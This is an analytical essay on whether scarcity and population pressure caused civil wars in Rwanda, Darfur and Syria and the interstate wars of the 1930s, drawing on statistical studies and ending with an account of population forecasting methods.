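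The world trend does not refute Acemoglu and colleagues, because the number of people who depend on the land can keep rising while population growth slows. The world also has many more independent states than in 1946, and more than three times as many people. In 2025 about 244,600 people died in organised violence, including massacres of civilians, or about 3 in every 100,000 people worldwide.

Some of the countries with the fastest-growing populations have avoided civil war. Zambia and Malawi each had around 4 million people or fewer at independence in 1964, and each now has more than 20 million. Zambia has plenty of land, but Malawi is harder for neo-Malthusians to explain. It is poor and crowded, most of its people farm, and its economy has grown slowly. Neo-Malthusians would expect population growth to be most dangerous under these conditions. The populations of Niger, Mali and the Democratic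 Republic of Congo have also grown very fast, and all three countries were in conflict in 2025.

Fast population growth could raise the risk of civil conflict even if a few fast-growing countries have stayed peaceful. If it doubled the chance of a new conflict from 2 to 4 per cent a year, about two out of twenty fast-growing countries would still go sixty years without one, compared with about six out of twenty countries at the lower risk.

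## Whether shortages of land, water and food caused particular civil wars

Cross-country statistics can suggest that scarcity raises the risk of civil war, but they cannot explain why a particular war began when it did. Writers on both sides have therefore argued over individual wars. In the three most disputed cases, Rwanda, Sudan and Syria, nearly everyone agrees that people were short of land, water or food before the war. They disagree about whether the shortage helped to start the war or made it deadlier.

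### Rwanda, 1994

In April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Over the next three months, soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers killed about 800,000 members of the Tutsi minority, roughly three-quarters of all Tutsi in the country. They also killed many opponents of the government from the Hutu majority.

Rwanda was the most densely populated country in mainland Africa. Its population was growing by about 3 per cent a year, and over 90 per cent of its people relied on small farms. Until the mid-1980s farmers kept food output growing as fast as the population, much as Boserup would have expected. By the end of the decade they had taken up almost all the spare land and had too little pasture to keep cattle for manure.

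*Land Tenure Under Unendurable Stress* (André and Platteau, 1996) describes what this meant in one village in the north-west, where Catherine André spent about sixteen months between 1988 and 1993.

| | 1988 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 672 | 787 |
| Land owned per person (hectares) | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Households owning less than a quarter of a hectare | 36% | 45% |
| Households owning more than one hectare | 5% | 8% |
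| Men aged 20 to 25 living with their parents | 71% | 100% |

By 1993 the average person owned a plot about 29 metres by 29 metres. Much of the fall in this average since 1988 came about because one large landowner died and, after a dispute, the land went to outsiders. The last row leaves out young men who had moved away.

Land ownership was also becoming less equal. The law let people sell land only if they kept at least 2 hectares. Hardly anyone in the village had that much, but people sold land anyway. Of 247 sales that the researchers investigated, 65 per cent were distress sales, often to pay for food, medicine or a court case. The buyers were mostly households whose regular wage or craft income relieved the pressure on them and let them buy other families' land.

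Two of the village's four mediators recorded 68 serious disputes in a year. If the other two heard as many, there was more than one dispute for each of the village's 124 households. About 41 per cent were openly about land, and André and Platteau thought land was an underlying cause of many of the rest. Sons demanded fields from fathers who were still alive, and brothers turned away sisters who came home after a failed marriage.

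All but one of the villagers were Hutu, so hatred of Tutsi cannot explain most of the deaths there in 1994. The researchers later traced 28 of the dead, almost 5 per cent of the inhabitants. Ten had fairly large landholdings, including the only Tutsi, and five had a reputation as trouble-makers. Another five were young men who had joined militias. Seven were poor and malnourished, and probably died from the hardship of the war. André and Platteau concluded that the genocide gave villagers a chance to settle scores and redistribute land.

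That conclusion rests on very few cases. Four of the ten landowning victims belonged to one family. The list was incomplete, and the researchers compiled it from conversations with survivors and people who had worked with them, often without knowing who had killed whom. There were also political reasons for violence in the region. It was the president's home area, so it had benefited most from his rule, and it lay close to the fighting with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles.

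The political account of the genocide begins with that rebel army, the RPF, which invaded in 1990. In August 1993 Habyarimana signed a peace agreement that gave the RPF and the domestic opposition many cabinet posts. Hutu extremists who expected to lose power then planned the killing of Tutsi and of Hutu opponents. Homer-Dixon himself, writing with Valerie Percival in 1995, gave population and environmental pressure "at most a limited, aggravating role", though he later decided he had underrated scarcity.

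The planners needed many helpers, and one estimate puts the number of killers at 175,000 to 210,000. According to the Human Rights Watch investigator Alison Des Forges, officials promised farmers the fields of murdered Tutsi, and in some places they listed the households with no survivors, because only those households' land could be redistributed. A study of 402 Hutu men by Philip Verwimp found that the amount of land a man owned made no clear difference to whether he took part, but that perpetrators were more likely to rent much of their land or to earn a good income outside farming. Tenants may have obeyed because they depended on local leaders for land and work.

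Verpoorten (2011), in *Leave None to Claim the Land*, tested whether a larger share of Tutsi were killed in more densely populated areas, using data from 1,294 rural localities in Rwanda. She estimated the share killed in each by comparing the 1991 census with a 2005 list of survivors. To allow for differences in soil and climate, she compared localities within the same commune, a district of about 50,000 people. The share killed was 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher for each extra 100 people per square kilometre.

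This effect is small compared with the average death toll of 63 per cent. A locality with 630 people per square kilometre would have lost about 5 percentage points more of its Tutsi than one with 230. Death tolls differed much more between provinces. By the same measure, the killers murdered 78 per cent of Tutsi in Kibuye but 46 per cent in Gitarama, where resistance to the genocide was strongest.

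Density seems to have mattered only where many young men could not set up a household. Verpoorten used the share of men aged 25 to 35 who were unmarried as a sign of landlessness. She found that an extra 100 people per square kilometre made almost no difference where 10 per cent of these men were unmarried, but raised the death toll by about 2.4 percentage points where 40 per cent were. Population growth between 1978 and 1991 had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already leaving the most crowded areas.

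Verpoorten acknowledges that crowded places may also have had more to loot, or more tenants whom local leaders could order to kill. The death toll estimates are also rough, and she had to drop 96 localities where they were negative. Her evidence concerns how many people died once the killing had begun, so the killing may still have begun for political reasons.

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* drew heavily on the village André and Platteau studied to explain the genocide in Malthusian terms. Karol Boudreaux of the Mercatus Center, an American research institute that favours free markets, replied that government policy had kept people on the land. Habyarimana's government restricted moves to the towns, for example, so some of the crowding had a political cause.

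Rwanda has since become far more crowded. Its population rose from about 7 million in 1991 to 13.2 million at the 2022 census, or roughly 500 people per square kilometre. Fighting with Hutu insurgents continued in the north-west until the late 1990s. Rwanda has had no civil war since, though it has repeatedly sent troops into Congo. The economy has grown fast, and birth rates have fallen from over six children per woman to about four. The government has registered nearly all farmland, and it tolerates very little opposition. Rwanda's experience shows that density alone does not produce a genocide, but land disputes may still be dangerous there, because the calm depends partly on repression.

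### Darfur, 2003

Darfur, in western Sudan, is much less densely populated than Rwanda. Its population grew about sixfold between 1956 and 2003, but it still had only around 18 people per square kilometre, and much of the land is too dry to farm. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, wrote in 2007 that the war there "began as an ecological crisis, arising in part from climate change".

The argument starts with camel herders in the north, who moved south each year after the harvest. Farmers let the animals eat the stubble, and the animals manured the fields. When the rains failed in the 1970s and 1980s, the herders came earlier and stayed longer. Farmers, who were also short of food, ploughed more land and fenced off grazing. Arab herders and Fur farmers fought a local war between 1987 and 1989.

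Timing is the weak point in this argument. Michael Kevane and Leslie Gray found that rainfall in Darfur dropped around 1971 but showed no downward trend in the three decades before the war. *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (Selby, Dahi and colleagues, 2017) cites this result and adds that scientists had no solid evidence that greenhouse gases caused the Sahel's drought. A thirty-year shortage may have impoverished herders and created lasting quarrels, but it does not explain why a large war began in 2003.

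Government policy explains that better. In the 1970s the government had weakened the tribal authorities that settled disputes over grazing. In early 2003 two rebel groups, angry that Khartoum neglected the region, attacked government posts and destroyed aircraft at El Fasher. The army was already fighting in southern Sudan and did not trust its many soldiers from Darfur. The government therefore armed Arab militias, known as the Janjaweed, which burned villages and drove out their inhabitants. The UN estimated that about 300,000 people died, most of them from hunger and disease.

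Land still helps to explain who joined the militias. Many recruits came from northern camel-herding groups that had no recognised territory of their own. The Rizeigat of southern Darfur, Arab cattle herders whose leaders held an old grant of land, mostly stayed out of the war despite government pressure to join. This pattern fits unequal land rights better than drought, which affected people with and without such rights. The war was also not simply between herders and farmers, since many rebels were Zaghawa, who keep camels themselves.

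### Syria, 2011

The case for Syria is more precise because it links a measured drought to a count of migrants. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (2015) that the 2007–2010 drought was the worst in the instrumental record, and that human influence on the climate had made such a drought two to three times more likely. Crops failed, and as many as 1.5 million people left the countryside. Kelley and colleagues argued that these migrants crowded into the edges of cities that already suffered from unemployment and corruption, and that this contributed to the 2011 uprising.

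Selby and colleagues challenged every step of this argument. They agreed that north-eastern Syria had a severe drought. In the winter of 2007–08, Deir ez-Zor received only 12 per cent of its normal rain. But they found that the drought lasted three years at most and that only 2007–08 was exceptional. Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had above-average rainfall over the same three years. They also found no steady drying trend in the region, only large swings in rainfall and one unusually dry decade.

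The largest disagreement is about the number of migrants. The figure of 1.5 million came from a short news report that quoted one Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect that he meant the number of people affected by the drought, which the UN put at 1.3 million. The UN and the Syrian government usually estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had migrated, or perhaps 200,000 to 500,000 people. The table gives Selby and colleagues' rough calculation of the growth of Syria's towns and cities.

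| Source of urban growth, 2003–2010 | People |
|---|---|
| Births minus deaths | +1,500,000 |
| Refugees from Iraq | +1,500,000 |
| Ordinary migration from the countryside | +1,000,000 |
| Workers returning from Lebanon | +200,000 |
| Syrians who left the country | −450,000 |
| Extra migration from the north-east, 2008–09 | +200,000 to 500,000 at most |

The figure in the last row is between 4 and 12 per cent of the total, whereas Kelley and colleagues implied that drought migrants made up about half. Even this smaller share overstates the effect of drought, because some of these people would have left anyway. Neo-Malthusians could use the table to make a different argument, since natural increase added far more people to the towns than the drought did. But nobody has shown that these extra people made the uprising more likely.

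Farmers in the north-east had other reasons to leave. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342 per cent overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and prices at least tripled. A new law let landowners end tenancies immediately, and a late frost damaged the wheat. Selby and colleagues argue that the loss of subsidies mattered more than the drought because most wheat in the worst-hit province was irrigated. But the two causes are hard to separate, because farmers need fuel to pump groundwater and must pump more in a dry year, so the drought and higher fuel prices each made the other more harmful.

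The last step, from migration to war, has the least support. Mass protest took hold in Dara'a, a southern town with nearly normal rainfall. Its residents gave the president's envoy 13 demands, including political freedoms, the removal of the governor and cheaper fuel. None mentioned drought or migrants. Christiane Fröhlich conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, and in only one did anybody say that migrants from the north-east had joined the early protests. Other interviewees said the migrants had gone home when the trouble started. Interviews in Jordan would probably miss many of those migrants, so this evidence is only suggestive.

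The political scientist Cullen Hendrix (2017) found the argument that climate change had contributed to the drought convincing, but thought Kelley's team had done very little to show that the drought caused the war. Researchers still disagree about the role of climate change in the drought. Hsiang and Burke (2025) maintain that the team showed climate change probably intensified it, and propose a way to calculate the resulting risk of conflict.

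Some of the dispute comes from loose wording. Selby and colleagues point out that Kelley's team called the drought a possible "primary factor" in one place and said in another that it may have "contributed to the conflict". The evidence from Dara'a suggests that the drought was not a primary factor. The weaker claim is almost impossible to disprove, because a drought that ruined many thousands of farmers may have contributed something.

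### What studies of many conflicts find

Hsiang and Burke had earlier joined a fellow economist, Edward Miguel, to combine the results of 60 studies in 2013. Theirs is the most widely cited attempt to measure the effect of climate on conflict. They mostly compared different years in the same place, so that lasting differences between places, such as wealth or religion, could not distort the result. When temperature or rainfall was one standard deviation more extreme, conflict between groups rose by about 14 per cent and violence between individuals by about 4 per cent. A 14 per cent rise would turn a 2 per cent chance of a new civil war into about 2.3 per cent.

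Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues replied in 2014 that this average combined studies that were not comparable, since they covered different kinds of violence and used different measures of climate. The studies were also not independent, because many relied on the same data. Buhaug's team thought that the choice of studies and estimates favoured a large effect, too. When they recalculated the average for civil conflict using a different selection, they found no clear effect. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel answered that the critics had misclassified studies and made statistical errors, and that correcting these mistakes supported their original result.

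In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues published an assessment by 11 experts, including both Buhaug and Burke. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but not by much. Their individual best estimates attributed between 3 and 20 per cent of conflict risk over the past century to climate. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence well above it. They were least sure how climate leads to conflict. *Bridging Research and Policy on Climate Change and Conflict* (2018) reports that the same uncertainty had led the political scientist Joshua Busby to conclude that the evidence was too limited to tell governments which specific measures would reduce the risk.

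None of this research directly measures population pressure, which builds up far more slowly than a drought. A crowded district may suffer more from the same drought, but we cannot tell how much more from the average effect of weather.

### Herders and farmers in Africa

McGuirk and Nunn (2025), in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change, and Conflict in Africa*, describe one way a shortage could lead to conflict, in enough detail to test it. They studied groups that move their livestock with the seasons. In the wet season these herders graze their animals on their own dry lands while farmers elsewhere grow crops. After the harvest, the herders bring the animals to the farmers' fields. If the rains fail on the herders' land, they must leave early and arrive while the crops are still standing.

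To test this, McGuirk and Nunn divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared rainfall with violence between 1989 and 2018 (Tufts Now, 2025). They found that drought in the herders' territory led to conflict in neighbouring areas, whereas if drought led to violence only by making farmers poor, violence should follow drought on the farmers' own land. The violence was concentrated in farming areas and came only in the wet season, when crops are growing. They conclude that this mechanism accounts for a sizeable share of conflict in Africa, including civil conflict and attacks by religious extremists.

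The effect of drought on violence approached zero as herding groups gained a larger share of political power. Irrigation projects also reduced it, but other foreign aid did not. Both findings suggest that shortages of water and pasture can cause violence, and that governments can prevent much of it.

This is good evidence for a link between scarcity and violence because the researchers studied the effect of rainfall, an outside influence, in both peaceful and violent places. It supports only part of the story told about Darfur. The grazing disputes of the 1980s fit the pattern, but the government's campaign after 2003 was a response to a rebellion. Population growth could make such clashes more common if new farms block the herders' routes, but McGuirk and Nunn did not test the effect of population growth.

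### Choosing only places at war

Rwanda, Darfur and Syria became famous for their terrible wars, so, like Homer-Dixon's cases, they cannot show how often scarcity leads to war. Suppose 10 out of 100 districts with drought go to war, and so do 10 out of 100 districts with good rains. Drought then makes no difference to the risk of war. But a researcher who visits only the 10 dry districts at war will find failed crops, hungry migrants and quarrels over wells in all of them, and may wrongly conclude that drought made war more likely.

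In 2018, Courtland Adams and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred publications on climate and conflict. They found that researchers wrote most about countries with many battle deaths and those that were easy to study, such as former British colonies. A country's exposure to climate change did not explain how much attention it received.

Case studies can still reveal steps that statistics miss, but researchers could also study places that stayed at peace. Several would make useful comparisons:

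- **For Rwanda:** Murang'a in central Kenya also had an exceptionally dense farming population, and André and Platteau note that its land was even less equally divided than in their village. It had no massacre on anything like Rwanda's scale, although political leaders stirred up violence over land in other parts of Kenya.
- **For Darfur:** Burkina Faso went through the same Sahel droughts of the 1970s and 1980s, and its farmers and herders also quarrelled over land. It had several coups but no civil war until Islamist groups began their attacks around 2015.
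- **For Syria:** Jordan has far less water per person and had also taken in many Iraqi refugees. It had protests in 2011, but the king replaced his prime minister and promised reforms, and no war followed.

These comparisons show that scarcity is not enough to cause a civil war, though it may still raise the risk. The comparisons are also imperfect. Murang'a had no division like Rwanda's between Hutu and Tutsi, and no rebel army was advancing on it.

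Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, is a closer match because it was nearly as crowded, had the same two main groups, and had its own mass killings in 1993 after soldiers murdered the elected president. Tom Bundervoet found that people there were more likely to die where land was scarcer, which was also true in Rwanda. In both countries, the violence followed a struggle for control of the state.

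## Whether population pressure caused wars between states

A government that thinks its country has too little land for its people can attack a neighbour to take more. In the 1930s the leaders of Germany, Japan and Italy all said that their people needed more land. If population pressure has ever caused a modern war between states, the wars these three countries started are the most likely cases.

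### "Living space" and "surplus population"

The German geographer Friedrich Ratzel made *Lebensraum*, or "living space", a political idea around 1900. He thought of a state as something like an organism, which must grow or decline. Hitler turned this into a programme in *Mein Kampf* (1925–26). He wrote that Germany gained nearly 900,000 people a year and had four ways to feed them: have fewer children, farm its own land harder, export manufactured goods to pay for food, or take land. He thought that birth control would weaken the nation, that better farming would soon reach its limit, and that relying on exports would leave Germany vulnerable to Britain. He therefore chose to take land, mainly from Russia.

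His figure was out of date. Births had exceeded deaths by nearly that many a year before 1914, but by only about 500,000 a year in the mid-1920s and by fewer than 250,000 in 1933. Nazi propagandists also misled people about density by counting the British, Dutch and Belgian colonies as part of those countries' territory, which made Germany look far more crowded than any other country in Europe.

Japan had a better case, because its population was growing by almost a million a year and about four-fifths of the country is mountainous. Gladding (1933) wrote in *Japan's Population*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that two-thirds of Japanese farms were smaller than about one hectare. The United States, Canada and Australia admitted hardly any Japanese migrants, and after 1929 officials who worried about overpopulation also had to worry about unemployment. The army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern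 China, in 1931, and its supporters presented the region as an outlet for Japan's surplus population.

### Thompson's forecast

The American demographer Warren Thompson had warned of such wars in *Danger Spots in World Population* (1929). The Spectator's *Population and Policy* (1930) explains that he thought crowding was dangerous only when people in a crowded country learned how much more land others had. Time magazine left out this condition when it summarized his argument as "The more people, the more friction."

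The table scores his forecasts. The first three come from the book and the last from a speech in January 1934.

| Danger he named | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, in the western Pacific | Seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded the rest of China in 1937 and attacked South-East Asia in 1941 | Right |
| Central Europe, particularly Italy | Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Albania in 1939 and Greece in 1940 | Right |
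| The Indian Ocean, where a growing number of Indians might need land | India fought no war to win land for settlers | Wrong |
| Germany | Invaded Poland in 1939 and the Soviet Union in 1941 | Right, but Hitler was already in power |

The speech also contained his most precise forecast, that Japan's likely goals were the Philippines and the British and Dutch colonies in the Pacific (Evening Star, *Excess Population*, 1934). Japanese forces attacked all of them eight years later.

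Thompson's record is impressive, but he could have identified the right aggressors and still misjudged why they went to war. Japan and Italy also had strong armed forces and governments that felt cheated by the peace settlement of 1919. India was poorer than either, but Britain controlled its army. Germany invaded Poland, although Poland had a birth rate nearly twice Germany's and a great many underemployed farm workers.

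Thompson wanted countries with spare land to share it. He suggested that Australia admit farm workers from Germany, Italy and the Slav countries, that Italy take over the administration of Syria from France, and that an international court have the power to transfer unused territory. *Annotations*, a review of one of his later books, notes that he still expected more wars unless Japan, Germany and Italy received new land. He admitted that they would fill it within fifty years if the world's population kept growing at the same rate. The reviewer accepted his population figures but objected that he had never properly explained how population affects politics.

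### Comparison with peaceful neighbours

If crowding drove Germany, Japan and Italy to war, they should have been more crowded than countries that did not try to expand in the 1930s. The densities below, converted to people per square kilometre, come from *The shadow of the world's future* (1928) by the Australian statistician George Knibbs. The birth rates are approximate averages for 1930–33.

| Country | People per square kilometre | Births per 1,000 people a year |
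|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 259 | 15 |
| Belgium | 257 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 217 | 22 |
| Japan, without its colonies | 146 | 32 |
| Germany | 134 | 16 |
| Italy | 131 | 25 |
| Switzerland | 95 | 17 |
| Denmark | 78 | 18 |

Germany had about half as many people per square kilometre as Belgium and a lower birth rate than the Netherlands. Belgium and the Netherlands had colonies, but few Belgians or Dutch people had moved there, so emigration to the colonies does not explain why the two countries stayed peaceful.

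Japan looks more crowded if we count only arable land. By the figures in *The shadow of the world's future*, less than a fifth of the country was arable, which gives about 800 people per arable square kilometre. Britain had about as little arable land per person but bought most of its food abroad.

Italy, Germany and Japan all tried to increase their populations, which one would not expect of governments that had too many people to feed. Therborn notes that birth rates across Europe fell so far in the 1920s and 1930s that politicians from Fascists to Scandinavian Social Democrats worried that too few children were being born. Mussolini taxed bachelors and wanted to raise Italy's population from about 40 million to 60 million. The Nazis lent money to newly married couples and cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child. In 1941 Japan's government adopted a target of 100 million people by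 1960. All three governments wanted land for a larger population, partly because more people would mean more soldiers.

### Japan's settlers in Manchuria

In 1936 Japan's government adopted a plan to settle a million farming households, or about five million people, in Manchuria over twenty years. Even if fully carried out, the plan would have moved an average of 250,000 people a year, only about a quarter of Japan's annual population growth.

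By 1945 only about 300,000 settlers had gone to Manchuria, including many teenage boys in youth brigades. That was less than four months of Japan's population growth, spread over more than a decade. Manchuria already had over 30 million inhabitants, and the authorities obtained much of the settlers' land by forcing Chinese and Korean farmers to sell it cheaply. The authorities placed many settlements in the north to help hold the region against guerrillas and the Soviet Union. About 80,000 settlers died after the Soviet army invaded in August 1945.

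The war used up the surplus workers. After 1937 the army and the arms factories took so many young men that Japanese villages ran short of labour, and recruiters struggled to find families willing to move to Manchuria. The number of Koreans in Japan rose to about two million by 1945, many of them conscripted workers. Far more people therefore moved into the supposedly overcrowded islands than left them for Manchurian farms. Germany was also short of workers by the late 1930s, and by 1944 it was using more than seven million foreign labourers and prisoners of war.

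Still, many Japanese sincerely believed that their country had too many people. Some organisers who had promoted emigration before 1945 went back to sending "surplus people" to South America after the war, when Japan no longer had an empire to justify.

### The fear of blockade

Germany and Japan had reason to fear for their supplies, though they were not short of living space in the way their leaders claimed. During the First World War, Britain's naval blockade contributed to the deaths of several hundred thousand German civilians from hunger and disease, and the Allies did not fully lift it until eight months after the fighting ended. In November 1937 Hitler told his military chiefs that Germany could not rely on trade because Britain controlled the sea routes.

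Trade had also become harder in peacetime. The volume of world trade fell by roughly a quarter between 1929 and 1932 as governments raised tariffs. Britain began to favour goods from its empire, and from 1933 British and Dutch colonies limited imports of Japanese cloth. A Japanese minister could reasonably have doubted that Japan would sell enough exports to pay for imported food, even if, as Simon argued, buying food was cheaper than conquering land.

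This fear was about access to supplies, which a country can lose whatever the size of its population. It was also partly self-fulfilling. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops had occupied southern Indochina. *Critical Analysis of Two System Level Approaches to the Study of War* (Pearson, Rudd and Baumann, 1978) points out that Japan's leaders then knew for certain that they would soon run out. But Japan could have expanded its influence through trade instead of invading China, and President Roosevelt could have dropped his objections to Japan's actions there. The oil shortage helps to explain why Japan attacked in December 1941, but not why it was already at war in China.

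Quincy Wright, whose *A Study of War* was the standard work on the subject, concluded that population growth might require a government to act but never made war necessary. According to Choucri, Wright thought expansionist policies resulted more from unsound economic theories than from population change. Germany and Japan fit that judgement well, because their leaders believed that a growing nation must own the land that feeds it.

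### After 1945

The defeat of Germany and Japan severely tested this belief. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, and some twelve million Germans fled or were driven from eastern Europe. By 1950 about eight million of them had settled in West Germany, which then had around 200 people per square kilometre, 50 per cent more than Germany had in the 1920s. Japan lost its whole empire and took back more than six million soldiers and civilians. By 1950 it had about 225 people per square kilometre.

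Income per head roughly tripled in West Germany and rose about fivefold in Japan between 1950 and 1970, although the theory of living space implied that both countries would become poorer or go to war again. West Germany started recruiting workers from Italy in 1955. Japan's birth rate halved between 1947 and 1957. Hitler had rejected limiting births as a remedy for population pressure, but Japan did so easily and without weakening itself.

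The recovery shows that neither country needed more land to support its people. They needed customers and secure supplies, and the wars they had started cut them off from both. The comparison does not prove that either country could have done as well in 1935, because after 1945 the United States gave them aid, protected their sea routes and opened its market to their goods, while other countries gradually lowered their tariffs.

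### Population and war in the statistics

Two countries are too few to show whether population growth usually makes wars between states more likely. In *Nations in conflict*, Choucri and North (1975) tested lateral pressure theory with a statistical model of the great powers from 1870 to 1914. The model had separate equations for expansion, clashes of interest, military spending, alliances and violence.

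Besides leaving out countries that stayed at peace, the theory combines its variables in a way that makes the effect of population hard to see. Pearson and colleagues ask what it means to multiply population by a measure of technology, such as steel output per head, and then divide by land area. The result is tonnes of steel per square kilometre. A country with 100 million people who each produce 0.1 tonnes therefore gets the same score as a country of equal area with 50 million people who each produce 0.2 tonnes, even though the first might be overcrowded and the second merely industrial.

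*Demographic Pressure and Interstate Conflict* (Diehl and Tir, 1998) avoided the selection problem by including every state between 1930 and 1989. It examined militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Cranmer and Siverson report that average population growth over the previous ten years raised a state's chance of being in such a dispute by about 7 per cent. The effect was mostly limited to minor powers, and advanced technology seemed to reduce it.

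Diehl and Tir found that fast-growing states were more often involved in disputes, but found little or no evidence that they were more likely to start them or that their disputes were more likely to become wars. A state that wants land for its people should be the one that attacks, whereas a state can be involved in a dispute simply because another state attacks it. Fast-growing states may have been in more disputes because many of them were new and had unsettled borders. Population density had hardly any effect on whether states were involved in disputes, whether they started them, or whether the disputes escalated.

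*Violent Adolescence* (2005) also found that population growth contributed to militarised disputes but density did not. It found that states at a middle level of development, such as Japan and Italy in the 1930s, were the most likely to fight. Very poor states lacked the means to pursue territorial claims, while rich ones relied more on services and trade and had less interest in land. *Environmental Scarcity and International Conflict* reports the more pessimistic result that states with greater scarcity of resources such as fresh water, soil and fish were more often in militarised disputes.

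Cranmer and Siverson disagree with Diehl and Tir about who starts disputes. They counted the disputes that each state began between 1816 and 1994, leaving out those that never went beyond a verbal threat. Only democratic minor powers began more disputes after their populations grew. Cranmer and Siverson suggest that elected leaders respond more quickly when a growing population needs more.

The timing makes this explanation doubtful. The effect was strongest for population growth over the previous three years and faded over longer periods. People added in the previous three years would mostly be infants or immigrants, and a shortage of jobs or farmland would take much longer to develop. Cranmer and Siverson also estimated 220 effects, from eleven variables over twenty time spans, so they could expect about eleven to look significant by chance.

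Cranmer and Siverson's most useful result is that states whose population grew while their energy use fell began more disputes, as lateral pressure theory predicts. But if these states had been seeking resources, they should also have begun more disputes over territory, and there was little sign of that. Cranmer and Siverson suspect that leaders facing economic trouble started disputes abroad to distract their citizens.

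Wars fought openly to gain territory have been rare since 1945. By Choucri's count, only three of 191 violent conflicts between 1945 and 1980 were wars of national expansion. In a closer study of 45 conflicts, she rated the importance of each population factor from 1 to 5. Ethnic and similar divisions scored 3.6 on average in the cases where they played a part, compared with 2.7 for population pressure on resources and 1.9 for the rate of population growth.

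Population change may also lead indirectly to war between states. *Population and Security* (Goldstone, 2002) argues that population change seldom raises the risk of war between stable states, but that civil conflicts can spread across borders. Its examples include the Iran-Iraq War, which followed Iran's revolution, and the wars that followed the collapse of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Rwanda invaded Zaire in 1996, partly to attack the Hutu forces who had fled there after the genocide. If land shortage worsened the genocide, it also contributed a little to that invasion.

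### Oil and water

Oil is more closely connected with war between states than farmland is. The economists Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found in 2015 that two neighbours were more likely to fight if one of them had oilfields close to the border. The political scientist Jeff Colgan estimated that oil had contributed to between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973. It often contributed indirectly, for example by paying for an aggressive leader's army. Emily Meierding, who studied the supposed oil wars of the past century, concluded that states almost never fight major wars just to seize oil.

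Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 gives little support to the argument that population pressure causes wars between states. Iraq had fewer than 20 million people and huge oil reserves of its own, and its government was short of money after its war with Iran.

Governments nearly always negotiate over shared rivers, even though people cannot do without water. The geographer Aaron Wolf and his colleagues recorded 1,831 dealings between states over water from 1948 to 1999, of which about two-thirds were cooperative. Only 37 involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbours. Over the same period, governments signed more than 150 water treaties. Goldstone explains that war over a river seldom makes sense because most fresh water goes to irrigation. A country that loses some of its water can irrigate more efficiently, switch from rice to a crop that needs less water, or import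 food, all of which cost far less than fighting. India and Bangladesh reached a treaty over the Ganges, and Israel and Jordan reached one over the Jordan. Hungary and Slovakia took their dispute over the Danube to an international court.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones. It survived several wars between them. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty. The two countries fought for four days in May over the attack, not over a shortage of water. India kept the treaty suspended after the ceasefire, and in June its home minister said it would never be restored. The same month, a court of arbitration found that the treaty does not allow one side to suspend it, but India does not recognise the court. India lacks the reservoirs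 to hold back the western rivers for long. Pakistan, which depends on them for most of its irrigation, has said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its share as an act of war.

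## How population forecasts have done and what they say now

Warren Thompson's warnings, like most claims that population growth will bring war, depended on a forecast of where that growth would occur. Since the late 1950s the UN has forecast the world's population well, but its forecasts for single countries have been much less accurate. Most earlier forecasts proved wrong within a generation or two, usually because they were too low.

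### How to forecast a population

The simplest way to forecast population is to draw a smooth curve through past totals and extend it. The forecaster needs no information about births or deaths, but has to choose a type of curve, and curves that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts.

Demographers now mostly use the cohort-component method. They divide the population by age and sex, move each group forward in time, subtract deaths, add births and adjust for migration. Suppose a country has 30 million people under 25, 20 million aged 25 to 49 and 10 million aged 50 to 74, and that everybody dies at 75 and nobody migrates. Over the next 25 years the oldest 10 million die, the 20 million become the oldest group and the 30 million become the middle group. If those 30 million form 15 million couples who have two children each, there are 30 million new people under 25, and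 the total rises from 60 to 80 million.

| Time | Population with two children per couple (millions) | Population with 1.5 children per couple (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 60 |
| In 25 years | 80 | 72.5 |
| In 50 years | 90 | 69.4 |
| In 75 years | 90 | 52.0 |

With two children per couple, the country's population still grows by half, because past growth has left it with many future parents. Demographers call this population momentum. Even with 1.5 children per couple, the population grows for a generation before it falls.

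The method's accuracy depends on its assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Until the 2010s the UN showed how much these assumptions might matter by publishing high and low variants, in which women had half a child more or fewer than in the main projection. It did not estimate how likely each variant was. The UN now simulates thousands of possible paths for births per woman and life expectancy in each country, based on that country's past and on what happened elsewhere. It runs each path through the cohort-component method and uses the middle result as its main projection. If world population peaks before 2100 in 80 per cent of the simulations, the UN reports an 80 per cent chance of a peak.

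### Pearl and Reed's curve

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the American censuses since 1790. In it, the growth rate falls steadily as the population approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = 3.13 per cent × (1 − population / 197 million)

Pearl later found that fruit flies in milk bottles followed the same kind of curve. The table compares the population given by the 1920 formula with later American censuses.

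| Year | Curve (millions) | Census (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | less than 1 per cent |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +4 per cent |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 150.7 | −1 per cent |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17 per cent |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34 per cent |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 | −43 per cent |

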